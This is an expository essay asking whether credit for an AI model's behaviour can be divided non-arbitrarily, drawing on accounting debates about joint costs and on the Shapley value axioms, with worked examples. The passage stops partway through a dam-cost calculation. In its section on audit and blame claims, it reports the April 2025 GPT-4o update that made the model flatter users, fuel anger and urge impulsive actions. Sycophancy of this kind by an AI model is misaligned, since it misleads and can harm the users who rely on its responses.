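# Is Credit for an AI Model's Behaviour Inherently Arbitrary?

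## What does it mean to credit a model's behaviour to its parts?

In machine learning, attribution means assigning credit for a model's output to the things that produced it. If a language model suggests a diagnosis, for example, an attribution method can score each symptom in the prompt by how much it mattered. When symptoms affect the output jointly, different methods divide the credit differently. Accountants had the same problem with costs that serve several purposes at once. In the 1970s, the accountant Arthur Thomas argued that every division of such a cost is arbitrary, and others replied that principles of fairness determine one correct division. How far this dispute applies to AI depends on what people claim when they assign credit, and on what they assign it to.

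### The model and its parts

These models are neural networks: layers of simple processing units, called neurons, joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Developers feed a network examples, and when it makes mistakes, a training algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Nobody writes down the rules that turn its inputs into outputs. A general-purpose model first goes through pre-training on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. Post-training then refines it for particular uses, for instance by rewarding the outputs people prefer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes the strategies a model learns as "inscrutable" to its developers and spread over billions of computations for every word.

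Researchers give credit to three kinds of thing, which Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, set side by side:

- **Input features** are the pieces of what the model receives, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a prompt.
- **Internal components** are pieces of the network itself. A component may be one neuron, a whole layer, or an attention head (a unit that helps the model pick out which other words matter for the one at hand). It may also be a circuit, a subset of components and connections that researchers hold to produce a behaviour.
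- **Training examples** are the data from which the model learned. Crediting them means estimating how the model would behave if the data had been different.

Three research communities study how a model's behaviour depends on its input features, its internal components and its training data. They have separate vocabularies, but Zhang and colleagues argue that they mostly use the same techniques. The simplest is to remove something and see what changes. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in each case. For features, the analyst masks part of the prompt. For components, they switch off or replace a piece of the network during a run, which is called ablation. For training data, they train new models on subsets of the examples, which takes far more computation.

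Removing a single part sometimes shows clearly what it contributed. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". When they subtracted the part of the model's internal state that represented "rabbit", the new line ended in "habit".

Credit is harder to assign in other cases. Butler and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, a version of the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about diverting a runaway trolley. They had altered it so that one answer was plainly right, but the model chose that answer only 8% of the time. SHAP, a widely used method for crediting input features, attributed the error mainly to individual occurrences of the word "trolley". Yet swapping "trolley" for "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect. When the researchers replaced four words together (two occurrences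 of "trolley", plus "pulling" and "lever"), the failure rate fell to nearly zero. That result doesn't show how much of the effect was due to any one of the words, such as "lever".

### Two factors and a total of 60

The difficulty is easier to see with just two factors, A and B. They could be two words, two attention heads or two batches of training data, since the arithmetic is the same. The outcome is a score for how strongly the model shows some behaviour.

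| Factors present | Outcome |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| A alone | 20 |
| B alone | 10 |
| A and B | 60 |

A table like this is a **worth function**, which gives the outcome v(S) for every subset S of the factors. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the idea with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. In their example, v(S) is the profit when exactly the employees in S turn up. The table needs four lines for two factors and 1,024 for ten. Each further factor doubles the number, so nobody can fill in the whole table for a long prompt.

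The **marginal contribution** of a factor is the change in the outcome from adding it to a given subset of the others, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This change usually depends on the subset. A contributes 20 when added to nothing and 60 − 10 = 50 when added to B. B contributes 10 when added to nothing and 60 − 20 = 40 when added to A. The difference for each factor is 30, which is the **interaction**, the part of the joint effect that neither factor produces alone (60 − 20 − 10).

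Now suppose somebody wants to split the total of 60 into **shares**, one for each factor. An obvious procedure is to add the factors one at a time and credit each with the amount it adds at that point.

| Rule | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add A first, then B | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Add B first, then A | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Split the total equally | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Remove each factor in turn | 50 | 40 | 90 |
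| Try each factor alone | 20 | 10 | 30 |

B gets twice as much credit as A when A is added first, but A gets five times as much as B when B is added first. Both calculations use the same four outcomes from the same system. The ranking reverses only because the 30 goes entirely to whichever factor is added last.

If a division gives each factor at least what it produces alone, and at most that plus the interaction, then A gets 20 + 30t and B gets 10 + 30(1 − t), for some t between 0 and 1 that is not in the table of outcomes. Adding A first means t = 0, adding B first means t = 1, and splitting the total equally means t = 1/3. Averaging over the two orders means t = 1/2, which gives A 35 and B 25. This average is the Shapley value, the division that the fairness arguments favour.

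The fourth line of the table shows something different, the **removal effect**, which is the change in the outcome when one removes or replaces a named factor, or a set of factors, in a stated way. Removing A takes the outcome from 60 to 10, a loss of 50, and removing B takes it from 60 to 20, a loss of 40. These losses add up to 90, although removing both factors lowers the outcome by only 60. Removing either factor also removes the interaction between them, so the sum counts the interaction twice. Removal effects are therefore not shares, and it is a mistake to read them as percentages of the total.

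Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that several established methods use the same calculation, v(D) − v(D∖{i}), where D is the full set of factors. They also describe the reverse calculation, v({i}) − v(∅), which measures the effect of each factor on its own. In this example, it gives 20 and 10 and leaves out the interaction.

Removal can also give parts too little credit. If A and B were duplicates, each sufficient for the full 60, removing either one alone would change nothing, but removing both would lose all 60. Something close to this happens with training data. Butler and colleagues studied an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures. They found that a cluster of dog images with similar silhouettes, which they class as redundant, heavily influenced its prediction for one picture of a horse. For a picture of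 a car, they found the opposite pattern, in which images of a sports car, a yellow truck and a red delivery vehicle worked together.

The room for disagreement about credit varies between systems and between parts of the same system. If A and B together yielded 30 instead of 60, there would be no interaction, and adding A first, adding B first or removing each in turn would all credit A with 20 and B with 10. Some parts of real models are close to that. In *ProxySPEX* (2025), Butler and colleagues examined attention heads on questions from a general-knowledge test. They report that heads in the early layers contributed largely independently, while interactions mattered more in later layers, mostly among heads of the same layer.

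A trained model does not come with a worth function, as Chen and colleagues stress, so the analyst has to construct one. Most models need a complete input, so "B is absent" has to mean something like "B is replaced by a stand-in value, the baseline", and Chen and colleagues concede that the choice of baseline can be "somewhat arbitrary". Covert and colleagues break every removal-based method into three decisions: how to remove a factor, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the results. The first two produce the table of outcomes, and the third turns it into credit. In the example of A and B, two analysts can disagree only about the summary because the table is given, but with a real model they may also disagree about how to produce the table.

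### Three senses of "arbitrary"

The word comes into this subject from arguments about money. Young (1985), in *Cost Allocation*, reproduces planning figures from the Tennessee Valley Authority, the American public agency that began building dams in the 1930s for navigation, flood control and power. Works for navigation alone would have cost about $163.5 million, works for flood control and power $367.4 million, and works for all three $412.6 million. Navigation therefore costs $163.5 million if planners count it first and $45.2 million if they count it last. The $412.6 million is a **joint cost** because the agency incurs it for several purposes at once, and it is not the sum of separate costs for each. Here the purpose counted last is charged less, whereas with A and B the one counted last gets more credit, but in both cases the amount depends on the order.

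In 1938 the agency stated that it had divided its costs by judgment and not by any one formula, though Young recounts that it had in fact used a formula and then rounded the results. Ransmeier, who reviewed the episode in 1942, likened pure judgment to a "trance method" of valuation. A figure reached in a trance is arbitrary in the most familiar sense, because there is no reason to choose it over another. We can call such a choice *unreasoned*.

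A choice can also be *conventional*, when people adopt a rule by agreement because the facts leave several rules open. Driving on the left is the standard example. Young's proposed test for a principle of fairness belongs here, because a principle passes if it is compelling enough that parties with different interests would voluntarily accept it. Conventions can have reasons behind them, such as simplicity or precedent. Once a convention is in force, people can misapply it, and an outsider can catch the mistake.

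Thomas objected that a division is *uncheckable*, meaning that no observation could verify or refute it. He called such statements incorrigible. Suppose one analyst holds that A contributed 35 of the 60, and another holds that it contributed 30. They agree on all four outcomes, and switching A and B on or off again will only reproduce one of those four, so no such experiment can show that either analyst is wrong. By contrast, the statement that removing A lowers the outcome by 50 can be checked by removing A. If the outcome falls to 25 instead of 10, the statement is false.

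Credit can be arbitrary in the sense of being unreasoned without being uncheckable, and the reverse is also possible. An analyst might choose the replacement for a missing word on a whim, but anyone can test the resulting report that this replacement lowers the score by 50. Defenders of the Shapley value can give careful reasons for it, but experiments support 35 no more than 30 as the amount A really contributed. A good argument for a rule of division therefore shows that the rule is reasoned, but doesn't make its results checkable.

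### What audit claims and blame claims assert

People want credit assignments for different purposes, and one episode involves two of them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of the cause. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. If so, this is an example of interaction in an actual product.

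An audit of such an episode would produce findings of fact. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the audits it proposes as third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. An **audit claim**, then, asserts that something is the case, or that something meets or fails a stated standard, under stated conditions. The paper says that auditors should state the assumptions behind every finding, and that a finding should lapse when a key assumption stops holding. It also proposes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out material deception by the company.

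"No deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy" is an audit claim. OpenAI admitted it, and an outsider with access to its records could have confirmed or refuted it. "Without the thumbs signal, the updated model would have been less sycophantic" is also an audit claim, though testing it means training a second model. If an auditor reported that the thumbs signal accounted for 40% of the sycophancy, a reader could not begin to check that figure without knowing which rule the auditor had used to divide the credit, even though it would look like the same kind of finding.

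A **blame claim** is different because blame suggests both responsibility and culpability, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame*. Responsibility means only that an act can be identified with a person, so that she can reasonably be expected to answer for it. Culpability adds that she was in the wrong. A blame claim therefore requires somebody who can answer for what happened and a standard of conduct that they failed to meet. A reward signal cannot be at fault in this sense, but the people who chose it, or ignored a warning about its effects, can be. Philosophers also ask which reactions count as blaming and when they are appropriate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on blame.

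OpenAI treated the causes of the sycophancy separately from its own responsibility for it. It said only that the changes "may have" played a part. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt "slightly off", but the company launched it anyway because user tests were favourable. OpenAI said outright that this was the wrong decision and accepted responsibility for interpreting user feedback correctly, without working out how much of the sycophancy came from any one change.

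## Why did Arthur Thomas call the division of joint costs arbitrary?

Thomas made his case in two studies for the American Accounting Association, *The Allocation Problem in Financial Accounting Theory* (1969) and *The Allocation Problem: Part Two* (1974). His main example was depreciation, the practice of spreading the cost of a long-lived asset over the years in which a company uses it. If a company pays $1,000 for a machine that lasts three years, it divides the $1,000 among its expenses for those three years. The price of the machine is a joint cost of the three years, much as the cost of a dam is a joint cost of navigation and flood control.

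American accounting rules called for a "systematic and rational" division of this cost. *Accounting for depreciable assets* (Lamden, Gerboth and McRae, 1975) observed that many methods fit that description. A company could charge the same amount every year, more in the early or later years, or an amount based on how many units the machine produced. The rules gave no guidance on which method to choose, and the choice could change reported profits significantly. Lamden and colleagues hoped to narrow the options with better criteria, but Thomas thought no criterion could justify one method over all the others.

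### The argument, premise by premise

In his 1974 study, Thomas set three tests for an allocation. Rutherford (1979) quotes them in *Financial disclosure for diversified operations* and applies them to companies with several lines of business. An allocation should be additive, so that the parts sum to the total, and unambiguous, so that the chosen method yields only one set of parts. It should also be defensible, by which Thomas meant that the method could be defended "against all possible alternatives".

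Many methods pass the first two tests, including splitting the 60 equally between A and B and adding A first. The demand for a defence is much harder to meet because it requires showing that the chosen method is better than every alternative, not just giving a good argument for it.

Callen (1977), in *Financial Cost Allocations*, reconstructs why Thomas thought this impossible. Accountants usually justify depreciation by matching, the principle that a company should set its costs against the revenue they help to earn. Thomas concluded that only methods that follow the net revenue an asset contributes in each period could possibly be justified in theory. Under such a method, if a machine earns more in its third year than in its first, more of its cost is charged to the third year.

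The next premise is that assets rarely earn revenue by themselves. A delivery van brings in nothing without goods to deliver, and the goods may bring in little without the van. Thomas held that inputs interact like this throughout business. Callen agreed, noting that few projects would yield the same cash without the company's other assets.

Thomas accepted that an input can have an effect on its own, but he found nothing in the interaction between inputs that belongs to one more than another. An accountant can split the interaction evenly or assign all of it to any one input "with as good a justification as any other", in Thomas's words. A method meant to allocate by contribution therefore has no basis for dividing the interaction. The economist J. R. Gould objected on logical grounds that an accountant who allocates treats B as independent of A after stating that the two depend on each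 other.

The argument does not apply to every shared bill. Rutherford imagines a company that buys two widgets for £20 on a single invoice, one widget for each of two divisions. Either division could have bought its own widget for £10, so there is no interaction, and the accountant can trace £10 to each.

Interaction can also be present when the accounts don't record it. Rutherford's example is a group that owns a brewery and a commodity-broking business. A lender may charge the broker less interest because the brewery's assets back the loan. The broker gets this saving from belonging to the same group as the brewery, even though the brewery pays nothing and does nothing.

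### Callen's two projects

Callen illustrates the problem with two investments, A and B, that earn more together than separately. Each lasts three years and is worth nothing at the end.

| | A alone | B alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1,000 | $500 | $1,484 |
| Cash earned, year 1 | $278 | $94 | $450 |
| Cash earned, year 2 | $450 | $250 | $750 |
| Cash earned, year 3 | $500 | $250 | $800 |
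| Annual rate of return | 10% | 8% | 15% |
| Depreciation, year 1 | $178 | $54 | $227 |
| Depreciation, year 2 | $367 | $215 | $561 |
| Depreciation, year 3 | $455 | $231 | $696 |

The depreciation figures follow net revenue, as Thomas required. Each year's charge is the cash the project earns that year, minus its rate of return on the cost the company has not yet written off. In the first year, A alone earns $278, and 10% of $1,000 is $100, so the charge is $178. For the two projects together, the charge is $450 minus 15% of $1,484, or about $227.

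The separate charges for the first year, $178 and $54, add up to $232, which is $5 more than the $227 to be divided. An accountant might therefore charge one project its separate amount and the other project the remainder. If A is charged first, A's share is $178 and B's is $49, but if B is charged first, B's share is $54 and A's is $173. Callen adds that one could "just as reasonably" charge half of the total to each project, which would make A's share $113.50.

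The charge to A differs by only $5 between the two orders, but its profit differs by $83. If A comes first, it gets credit for $278 of the cash and is charged $178 of depreciation, for a profit of $100. If A comes second, it gets credit for $356 (the $450 minus B's $94) and is charged $173, for a profit of $183. The company's total profit is $223 either way.

The extra cash comes in while both projects are running, and it would disappear if either one stopped. The dates of purchase therefore don't settle which project was the addition. Even if the company already owned B when it bought A, the dates only record when it made each decision.

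### From arbitrary to incorrigible

Thomas concluded in his 1969 study that the allocations in company accounts were arbitrary and that accountants should stop making them. In his 1974 study, he added that the allocations were incorrigible, meaning that nobody could check them.

Thomas called the division of joint costs arbitrary because, as Rutherford stresses, there are too many reasonable bases for it and none is more reasonable than the others. Suppose a central purchasing department serves several divisions of a company. An accountant could reasonably split its cost in proportion to the number of purchases it makes for each division, the value of those purchases, or the time its staff spend on them.

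In a 1974 discussion paper, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets American accounting rules, suggested that a formula combining several bases might "average out inequities". The FASB seemed to assume that each method gives a rough estimate of a true share, since averaging makes sense when several instruments measure the same quantity with different errors. Rutherford, following Thomas, replied that there is no true share to estimate, because no ideal measure of benefit exists when inputs interact.

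The claim that allocations are incorrigible is therefore stronger than the claim that they are arbitrary, and it needs its own support, because a question can lack a conclusive answer today and still have a true one. Callen's example, like the earlier one with a total of 60, helps to show why Thomas thought that allocation questions have no true answer. The table already gives the cash flows for A alone, for B alone and for both, but they do not determine whether A's charge is $178 or $173.

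Real companies seldom have such a table. Rutherford notes that measuring an interaction usually means speculating about what would have happened if a division had stood alone, which is hard to audit. Better evidence could reduce this uncertainty, but it would not solve the problem Thomas identified, because even complete evidence would not show how to divide the interaction.

Leonard Eckel criticised Thomas's argument in detail in a 1976 article, *Arbitrary and Incorrigible Allocations*. He argued that the underlying problem was incorrigibility, and that arbitrariness was only one sign of it. He also thought Thomas had assumed, without saying so, that traditional accounts are presented as reporting market values. Without that assumption, it does not follow that accountants must stop allocating. They could instead redefine income so that some procedure uniquely satisfies a stated objective.

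This objection seems right about Thomas's recommendation. If "income" means the result of a published procedure, an accountant who reports it has not made a false or empty claim about anything else. But the figure then rests on a convention, and readers can check only whether the accountant followed it. This definition would not show that project A really earned $183 rather than $100, and somebody would still have to choose the objective.

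Almost twenty years after Thomas's second study, Grinyer and Kouhy (1993), in *Matching and incorrigibility*, described the problem of dividing joint costs as long-standing, unresolved and potentially important. They proposed modifying and reinterpreting matching while staying within generally accepted principles, partly because company law already incorporated them. Their stated aim was to alleviate the difficulty, which is more modest than showing that one division is true. Callen went further and argued that the Shapley value would be neither arbitrary nor incorrigible if accountants and their readers accepted three axioms.

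### How far a share can move

In 1971, between the two studies, Thomas published *Useful Arbitrary Allocations*, which discussed the **range of ambiguity**, the extent to which one recipient's share can vary with the choice of method. He later suggested an upper limit on a recipient's share, since an input arguably cannot contribute more than the company would lose without it. For A in the earlier example, that limit is 50.

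Rutherford works this out for a company with two divisions and a shared headquarters that costs 20. If they were independent, Division 1 would spend 15 on the same services and Division 2 would spend 8. Sharing therefore saves 3, and each division's range runs from its charge if it gets all of that saving to its charge if it gets none. The percentages below are the width of each range divided by its lower end.

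| | Division 1 | Division 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters costs | 12 to 15 (25%) | 5 to 8 (60%) |
| Total costs | 212 to 215 (1.4%) | 175 to 178 (1.7%) |
| Profit | 85 to 88 (3.5%) | 22 to 25 (13.6%) |

The same saving of 3 hardly affects total costs but matters a good deal for Division 2's profit. The two divisions' profits also have to add up to the company's profit of 110, so if Division 2 reports 23, Division 1 has to report 87.

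Ordinary accounting methods can produce shares outside these ranges. If the company divides the headquarters cost in proportion to each division's direct costs, Division 1 pays only 10.8, although the company would save 12 at headquarters by doing without that division. So a company can have reasons to reject some methods even when it has no conclusive reason to choose among the rest.

In another of Rutherford's examples, one large customer buys from both divisions and gets a 5% volume discount. The ordinary accounts show profits of 30 for Division 1 and 40 for Division 2. On its own, Division 1 could charge this customer the full price and earn 46. Division 2 on its own would lose the customer, have to cut its prices and earn only 10. The remaining 14 of the total profit of 70 is the interaction. Every method in the range splits this 14 between the divisions, giving Division 1 between 46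 and 60 and Division 2 between 10 and 24. The ordinary accounts therefore rank Division 2 above Division 1, the reverse of the ranking under every method in the range.

Rutherford considers whether companies could publish a share only when its range is narrow, say below 10%. But readers could often work out the missing figures by subtraction, and might get conflicting answers. In his example, a reader gets a profit of 60 for Division 1 by subtracting its published costs from its published sales, but 51 by subtracting Division 2's profit from the company's.

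### When an arbitrary division is useful

Thomas conceded in the 1971 article that an allocation might be unsuitable for general purposes but "highly useful for some specific purpose". A company may need one to meet a legal or institutional requirement. Or two parties may want to share a facility because that would be cheaper than building two. Several ways of splitting the bill could leave both better off, and they can agree on any of these without believing that it measures how much of the cost each one caused.

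The 1974 study also described allocations that do not affect a particular decision, which Thomas called sterilised. For example, when a factory makes two products from the same raw material, Thomas showed how to divide the joint cost so that managers would choose the same output as if they had considered only the extra cost of producing more. He compared using such a figure to taking a tranquillised skunk to the opera, because it may do no harm but still doesn't belong there.

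Rutherford points out that whoever designs a sterilised allocation must already know the right decision. The allocation can then lead a manager to that decision, but not to a better one than the manager would reach by using the unallocated figures properly. Its success is therefore no evidence that it divides the cost correctly. Thomas also doubted that published accounts could benefit much from agreed allocations, because the accounts have many readers, who share few goals and often cannot tell how a particular allocation affects them.

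### Why companies divide costs anyway

The economist George Stigler warned that dividing a common cost is irrational if it affects how much of a product a company makes. The company should make a product if the price at least covers its minimum marginal cost, the extra cost of making it. Adding a share of the head office's rent might make a worthwhile product look unprofitable, even though the company would pay the same rent without that product.

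Companies have not taken this advice. Gary Biddle and Richard Steinberg, in the volume edited by Young, cite a 1981 study in which 80% of the surveyed firms charged their divisions for some of the cost of corporate management and service departments. They also conclude that many management decisions depend on allocated costs, citing work by Hughes and Scheiner (1980), Fremgen and Liao (1981) and Thomas himself. Thomas returned to the subject in lectures at Lancaster in 1977 and expanded them into a book, *A behavioural analysis of joint-cost allocation and transfer pricing* (1980).

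Jerold Zimmerman asked in 1979 why rational people would want to allocate costs at all. He suggested, among other things, that a fixed charge for overheads works like a tax on division managers, who then spend less on perquisites. Biddle and Steinberg object that managers need not accept such a tax if they can find jobs elsewhere. They also note that any levy of the same size would have the same effect, even if there were no cost to allocate.

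Zimmerman also described a university that pays a fixed price for a long-distance telephone line. An extra call adds nothing to the bill, but it may make other callers wait. This delay is hard to measure directly, so Zimmerman suggested that charging staff a share of the fixed cost can stand in for it.

Cohen and Loeb (1987), in *Improving Performance Through Cost Allocation*, developed these ideas into a formal model. Headquarters makes a product that several divisions sell. Each division's manager knows the local market and would rather not work too hard. Headquarters can observe neither the market nor the manager's effort. Cohen and Loeb proved that some ways of charging the full production cost to the divisions leave the company better off than charging nothing, because the charges signal that the product is scarce and encourage managers to work harder. The paper also gives a practical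 scheme that raises profits, but its charges only approximately add up to the total cost.

These results answer Zimmerman's question well, but they don't refute Thomas, who had already accepted that an arbitrary figure could be useful. If a charge makes managers work harder, that confirms a prediction about their behaviour, but it doesn't show that each division was responsible for the amount it paid. The practical scheme would also fail Thomas's requirement that the parts sum exactly to the total.

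The choice of method can nevertheless affect how people judge part of a business. In 1975 Thomas urged the FASB not to introduce new incorrigible allocations into several kinds of report, including those on separate segments of a business. In its 1976 standard, the FASB told companies to allocate shared expenses "on a reasonable basis". A. G. Lurie's 1979 guide to the standard advised executives to consider how different methods would change the profitability ranking of their product lines.

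Such a change is easy to produce with an illustrative report that P. S. Kemp published in 1968 and Rutherford reproduces. Three divisions, X, Y and Z, have revenues of $100,000, $150,000 and $200,000. After their own expenses, they have $40,000, $50,000 and $30,000 left. The company also has shared expenses of $80,000, which the table divides in two ways.

| Profit as a share of revenue | X | Y | Z |
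|---|---|---|---|
| Shared expenses split equally | 13.3% | 15.6% | 1.7% |
| Shared expenses split by revenue | 22.2% | 15.6% | −2.8% |

Y has the highest margin if the divisions split the shared expenses equally, but X does if they split them by revenue. Z goes from a small profit to a loss. The shared expenses here are almost 18% of revenue. In another work from 1968, R. K. Mautz reported that financial analysts thought shared costs of 10% of sales, or even less, were enough to make divisional profit figures lose their significance.

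Kemp recommended leaving the $80,000 undivided and reporting only what each division contributes towards it. That avoids choosing between the two splits, but Rutherford shows that readers can draw the wrong conclusion from a division's contribution too. In his example, a division contributes £5,000 towards head office costs of £100,000, so it appears worth keeping. But closing it would cut those costs to £80,000 and raise the company's profit from £135,000 to £150,000.

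## Do fairness axioms single out one correct division?

Callen took his answer to Thomas from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked what each player can expect from a game in which groups earn more by cooperating. He listed a few conditions, or axioms, that a reasonable answer should meet, and proved that exactly one formula meets them all. Accountants who accept the axioms seem to have what Thomas asked for, a reason to prefer one method to every alternative.

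The economist Martin Shubik had brought the idea into accounting about fifteen years before Callen. *Incentives, Decentralized Control, the Assignment of Joint Costs and Internal Pricing* (Shubik, 1961) argued that managers' rewards should rise with the value of their decisions to the organisation, and examined the problems with common ways of assigning joint costs. Shubik proposed treating a firm's divisions as the players and using Shapley's axioms as rules for an accounting system.

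### Four axioms and a formula

Take a set N of n factors and a worth function v, with v(∅) = 0, and write φᵢ(v) for the share of factor i. The axioms are:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total, so Σφᵢ(v) = v(N).
- **Symmetry:** if two factors make the same marginal contribution to every subset that contains neither of them, they get equal shares.
- **Dummy:** a factor that adds nothing to any subset gets nothing.
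- **Additivity:** for any two worth functions v and w on the same factors, φ(v + w) = φ(v) + φ(w).

Shubik also listed the condition that the shares depend only on the worth function, so two divisions with the same figures get the same share, even if one is larger or its staff worked harder.

Additivity means that a company can divide its operating costs and its maintenance costs separately and get the same bills as if it had divided the total. Additivity sometimes leads to a natural rule. Young gives the example of Birmingham airport, where eleven types of aircraft used the runway in 1968–69. The cost of a runway for the smallest type is divided equally among all landings, the extra cost of making it suitable for the next type is divided equally among all landings except those of the smallest type, and so on. Under this rule, a Boeing 707 pays about 33 times as much per landing as a Fokker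 Friendship.

The formula that satisfies all four axioms is the Shapley value:

φᵢ(v) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over every subset S that does not contain i.

The first bracket is the proportion of the n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is the marginal contribution of i to S. With two factors, each weight is ½, so A gets ½ × 20 + ½ × 50 = 35, as found earlier. With three factors, a factor's contribution has weight 1/3 when it comes first, 1/6 when it comes second, after either one of the others, and 1/3 when it comes last.

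### Why only one formula fits

The proof breaks the worth function into very simple pieces. For any non-empty subset R, the primitive worth function u_R has the value 1 for every subset that contains all of R, and 0 for every other subset. Any worth function is a weighted sum of these:

v = Σ d_R u_R, where d_R = Σ (−1)^(|R| − |T|) v(T), summed over the subsets T of R.

In the example, u_A has weight 20, u_B has weight 10, and u_AB has weight 60 − 20 − 10 = 30, which is the interaction.

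A factor outside R adds nothing to the piece d_R u_R, so it gets nothing by the dummy axiom. The factors inside R are interchangeable, so they get equal shares by symmetry. These shares add up to d_R by efficiency, so each member of R gets d_R/|R|. By additivity, each factor's share of v is the sum of its shares of the pieces, which is 20 + 15 = 35 for A and 10 + 15 = 25 for B. The axioms therefore fix every share, so at most one rule can satisfy them. The Shapley value does satisfy them, so it is that rule.

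The proof is sound, and it shows how the axioms settle the question Thomas thought nothing could settle. A alone produces twice as much as B alone, so the two are interchangeable only within the piece worth 30, not in the example as a whole. Additivity lets the analyst divide that piece without considering what A and B produce separately, and symmetry then requires an equal split.

Someone who rejects just one of the axioms can reach a different answer:

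| Rule | A | B | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 35 | 25 | none |
| Add A first, then B | 20 | 40 | symmetry |
| Split the total equally | 30 | 30 | dummy |
| Divide in proportion to what each produces alone | 40 | 20 | additivity |
| Remove each factor in turn | 50 | 40 | efficiency |

### What symmetry and additivity assume

*Shapley Value as Applied to Cost Allocation* (Roth and Verrecchia, 1979) translated the axioms into assumptions about managers who would otherwise have to bargain, as Biddle and Steinberg explain in Young's volume. The dummy axiom follows if managers don't care whether they take part in a division that offers them nothing. Additivity follows if they are neutral about ordinary risk, meaning they are as willing to face a lottery over two allocation problems as a single problem with the average figures. Symmetry follows if they are neutral about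 bargaining risk, meaning a manager would accept half of a sum for certain instead of bargaining over it with one other person.

When managers have these preferences, the Shapley value equals what each of them expects to get from bargaining, so the firm can use it instead of having them bargain. But the assumption about bargaining risk means that managers believe they are equally able bargainers, and Boatsman and colleagues doubted in 1981 that many would believe this. Roth and Verrecchia allowed for other beliefs. A manager who expected to win two-thirds of the 30 would value A's position at 40 rather than 35.

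This defence also needs players who can bargain. Biddle and Steinberg observe that Shapley assumed players who evaluate their prospects and make decisions, whereas Callen applied the formula to investment projects. Such projects have no attitude to risk, so they cannot bargain in the way the defence requires.

Critics also object that additivity covers every pair of worth functions on the same factors, including ones that describe no real situation. Neyman (1989) proved in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that the axioms still single out the Shapley value when applied only to worth functions built by adding and subtracting the given one and its subgames, which are the same problem restricted to some of the factors.

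Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, replaced the additivity and dummy axioms with strong monotonicity, which requires that a factor's share not fall if its marginal contribution to every subset rises or stays the same. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule with this property.

The two-factor example shows how the argument works. A's marginal contributions in that example are 20 and 50. They are the same in a second case, where A and B each produce 20 alone and 70 together, so strong monotonicity requires A's share to be the same in both cases. A and B are interchangeable in the second case, so each gets 35. A must therefore get 35 in the original example too, which leaves 25 for B.

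For more factors, Young writes the worth function as a symmetric function minus some primitive ones. Subtracting a primitive function u_R does not change the marginal contributions of a factor outside R, so it cannot change that factor's share. That share is therefore the same as in a simpler problem whose answer is already known. Factors that belong to every R are interchangeable, so they split the remainder equally.

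Strong monotonicity is attractive in a firm because a manager who makes a division more efficient never gets a worse result for it. It also means that A's share cannot depend on a comparison with B unless that comparison shows up in A's own marginal contributions. The proportional rule gives A 40 in the original example and 35 in the new one, because B has become a stronger partner. The disagreement is again over whether A should get less for that reason.

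Another objection to the axioms is that they can create bad incentives. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, studied creators who can reach the same result in several ways, such as writing software from scratch or building on somebody else's library. They proved that the four axioms still lead to the Shapley value, calculated only from the route the creator took. Suppose a programmer's own code would be worth 1, but a library could supply a version worth 100 with no contribution from the programmer. The programmer would get more credit for writing the worse version (1) than for using the library (0).

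### Three ways to pay for a dam system

With three or more parties, a division can be fair to each party but unfair to a group of them. The **core** is the set of divisions under which no party or group pays more than it would cost to serve it alone. If c(S) is the cost of serving group S and xᵢ is the bill of party i, the bills of the members of every group S must add up to no more than c(S), and all the bills must add up to c(N), the cost of serving everyone. Ransmeier had proposed much the same test for the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1942.

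Because the bills cover the total exactly, the test is equivalent to requiring each party or group to pay at least what it adds to the cost of serving everyone else. If it pays less, the others are subsidising it. In the example of A and B, where the total is a benefit instead of a cost, the core contains every division that gives A between 20 and 50. That is the whole range from t = 0 to t = 1, so the core excludes very little here.

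Young tests several methods on the Authority's figures, after imagining a cost overrun that raises the total for all three purposes from $412.6 million to $515 million. The costs, in thousands of dollars, are:

| Purposes served | Cost |
|---|---|
| Navigation | 163,520 |
| Flood control | 140,826 |
| Power | 250,096 |
| Navigation and flood control | 301,607 |
| Navigation and power | 378,821 |
| Flood control and power | 367,370 |
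| All three | 515,000 |

Civil engineers usually divide the cost of such projects by the **separable costs remaining benefits** method. Each purpose first pays its separable cost, which is the amount it adds to the cost of a project serving the other two. For power this is 515,000 − 301,607 = 213,393. Each purpose's remaining benefit is the cost of separate works for it minus its separable cost, which for power is 250,096 − 213,393 = 36,703. The three separable costs leave 17,798 of the total uncovered, and the purposes share this in proportion to their remaining benefits. These total 57,240, so power's share is 11,412 and it pays 224,805 altogether.

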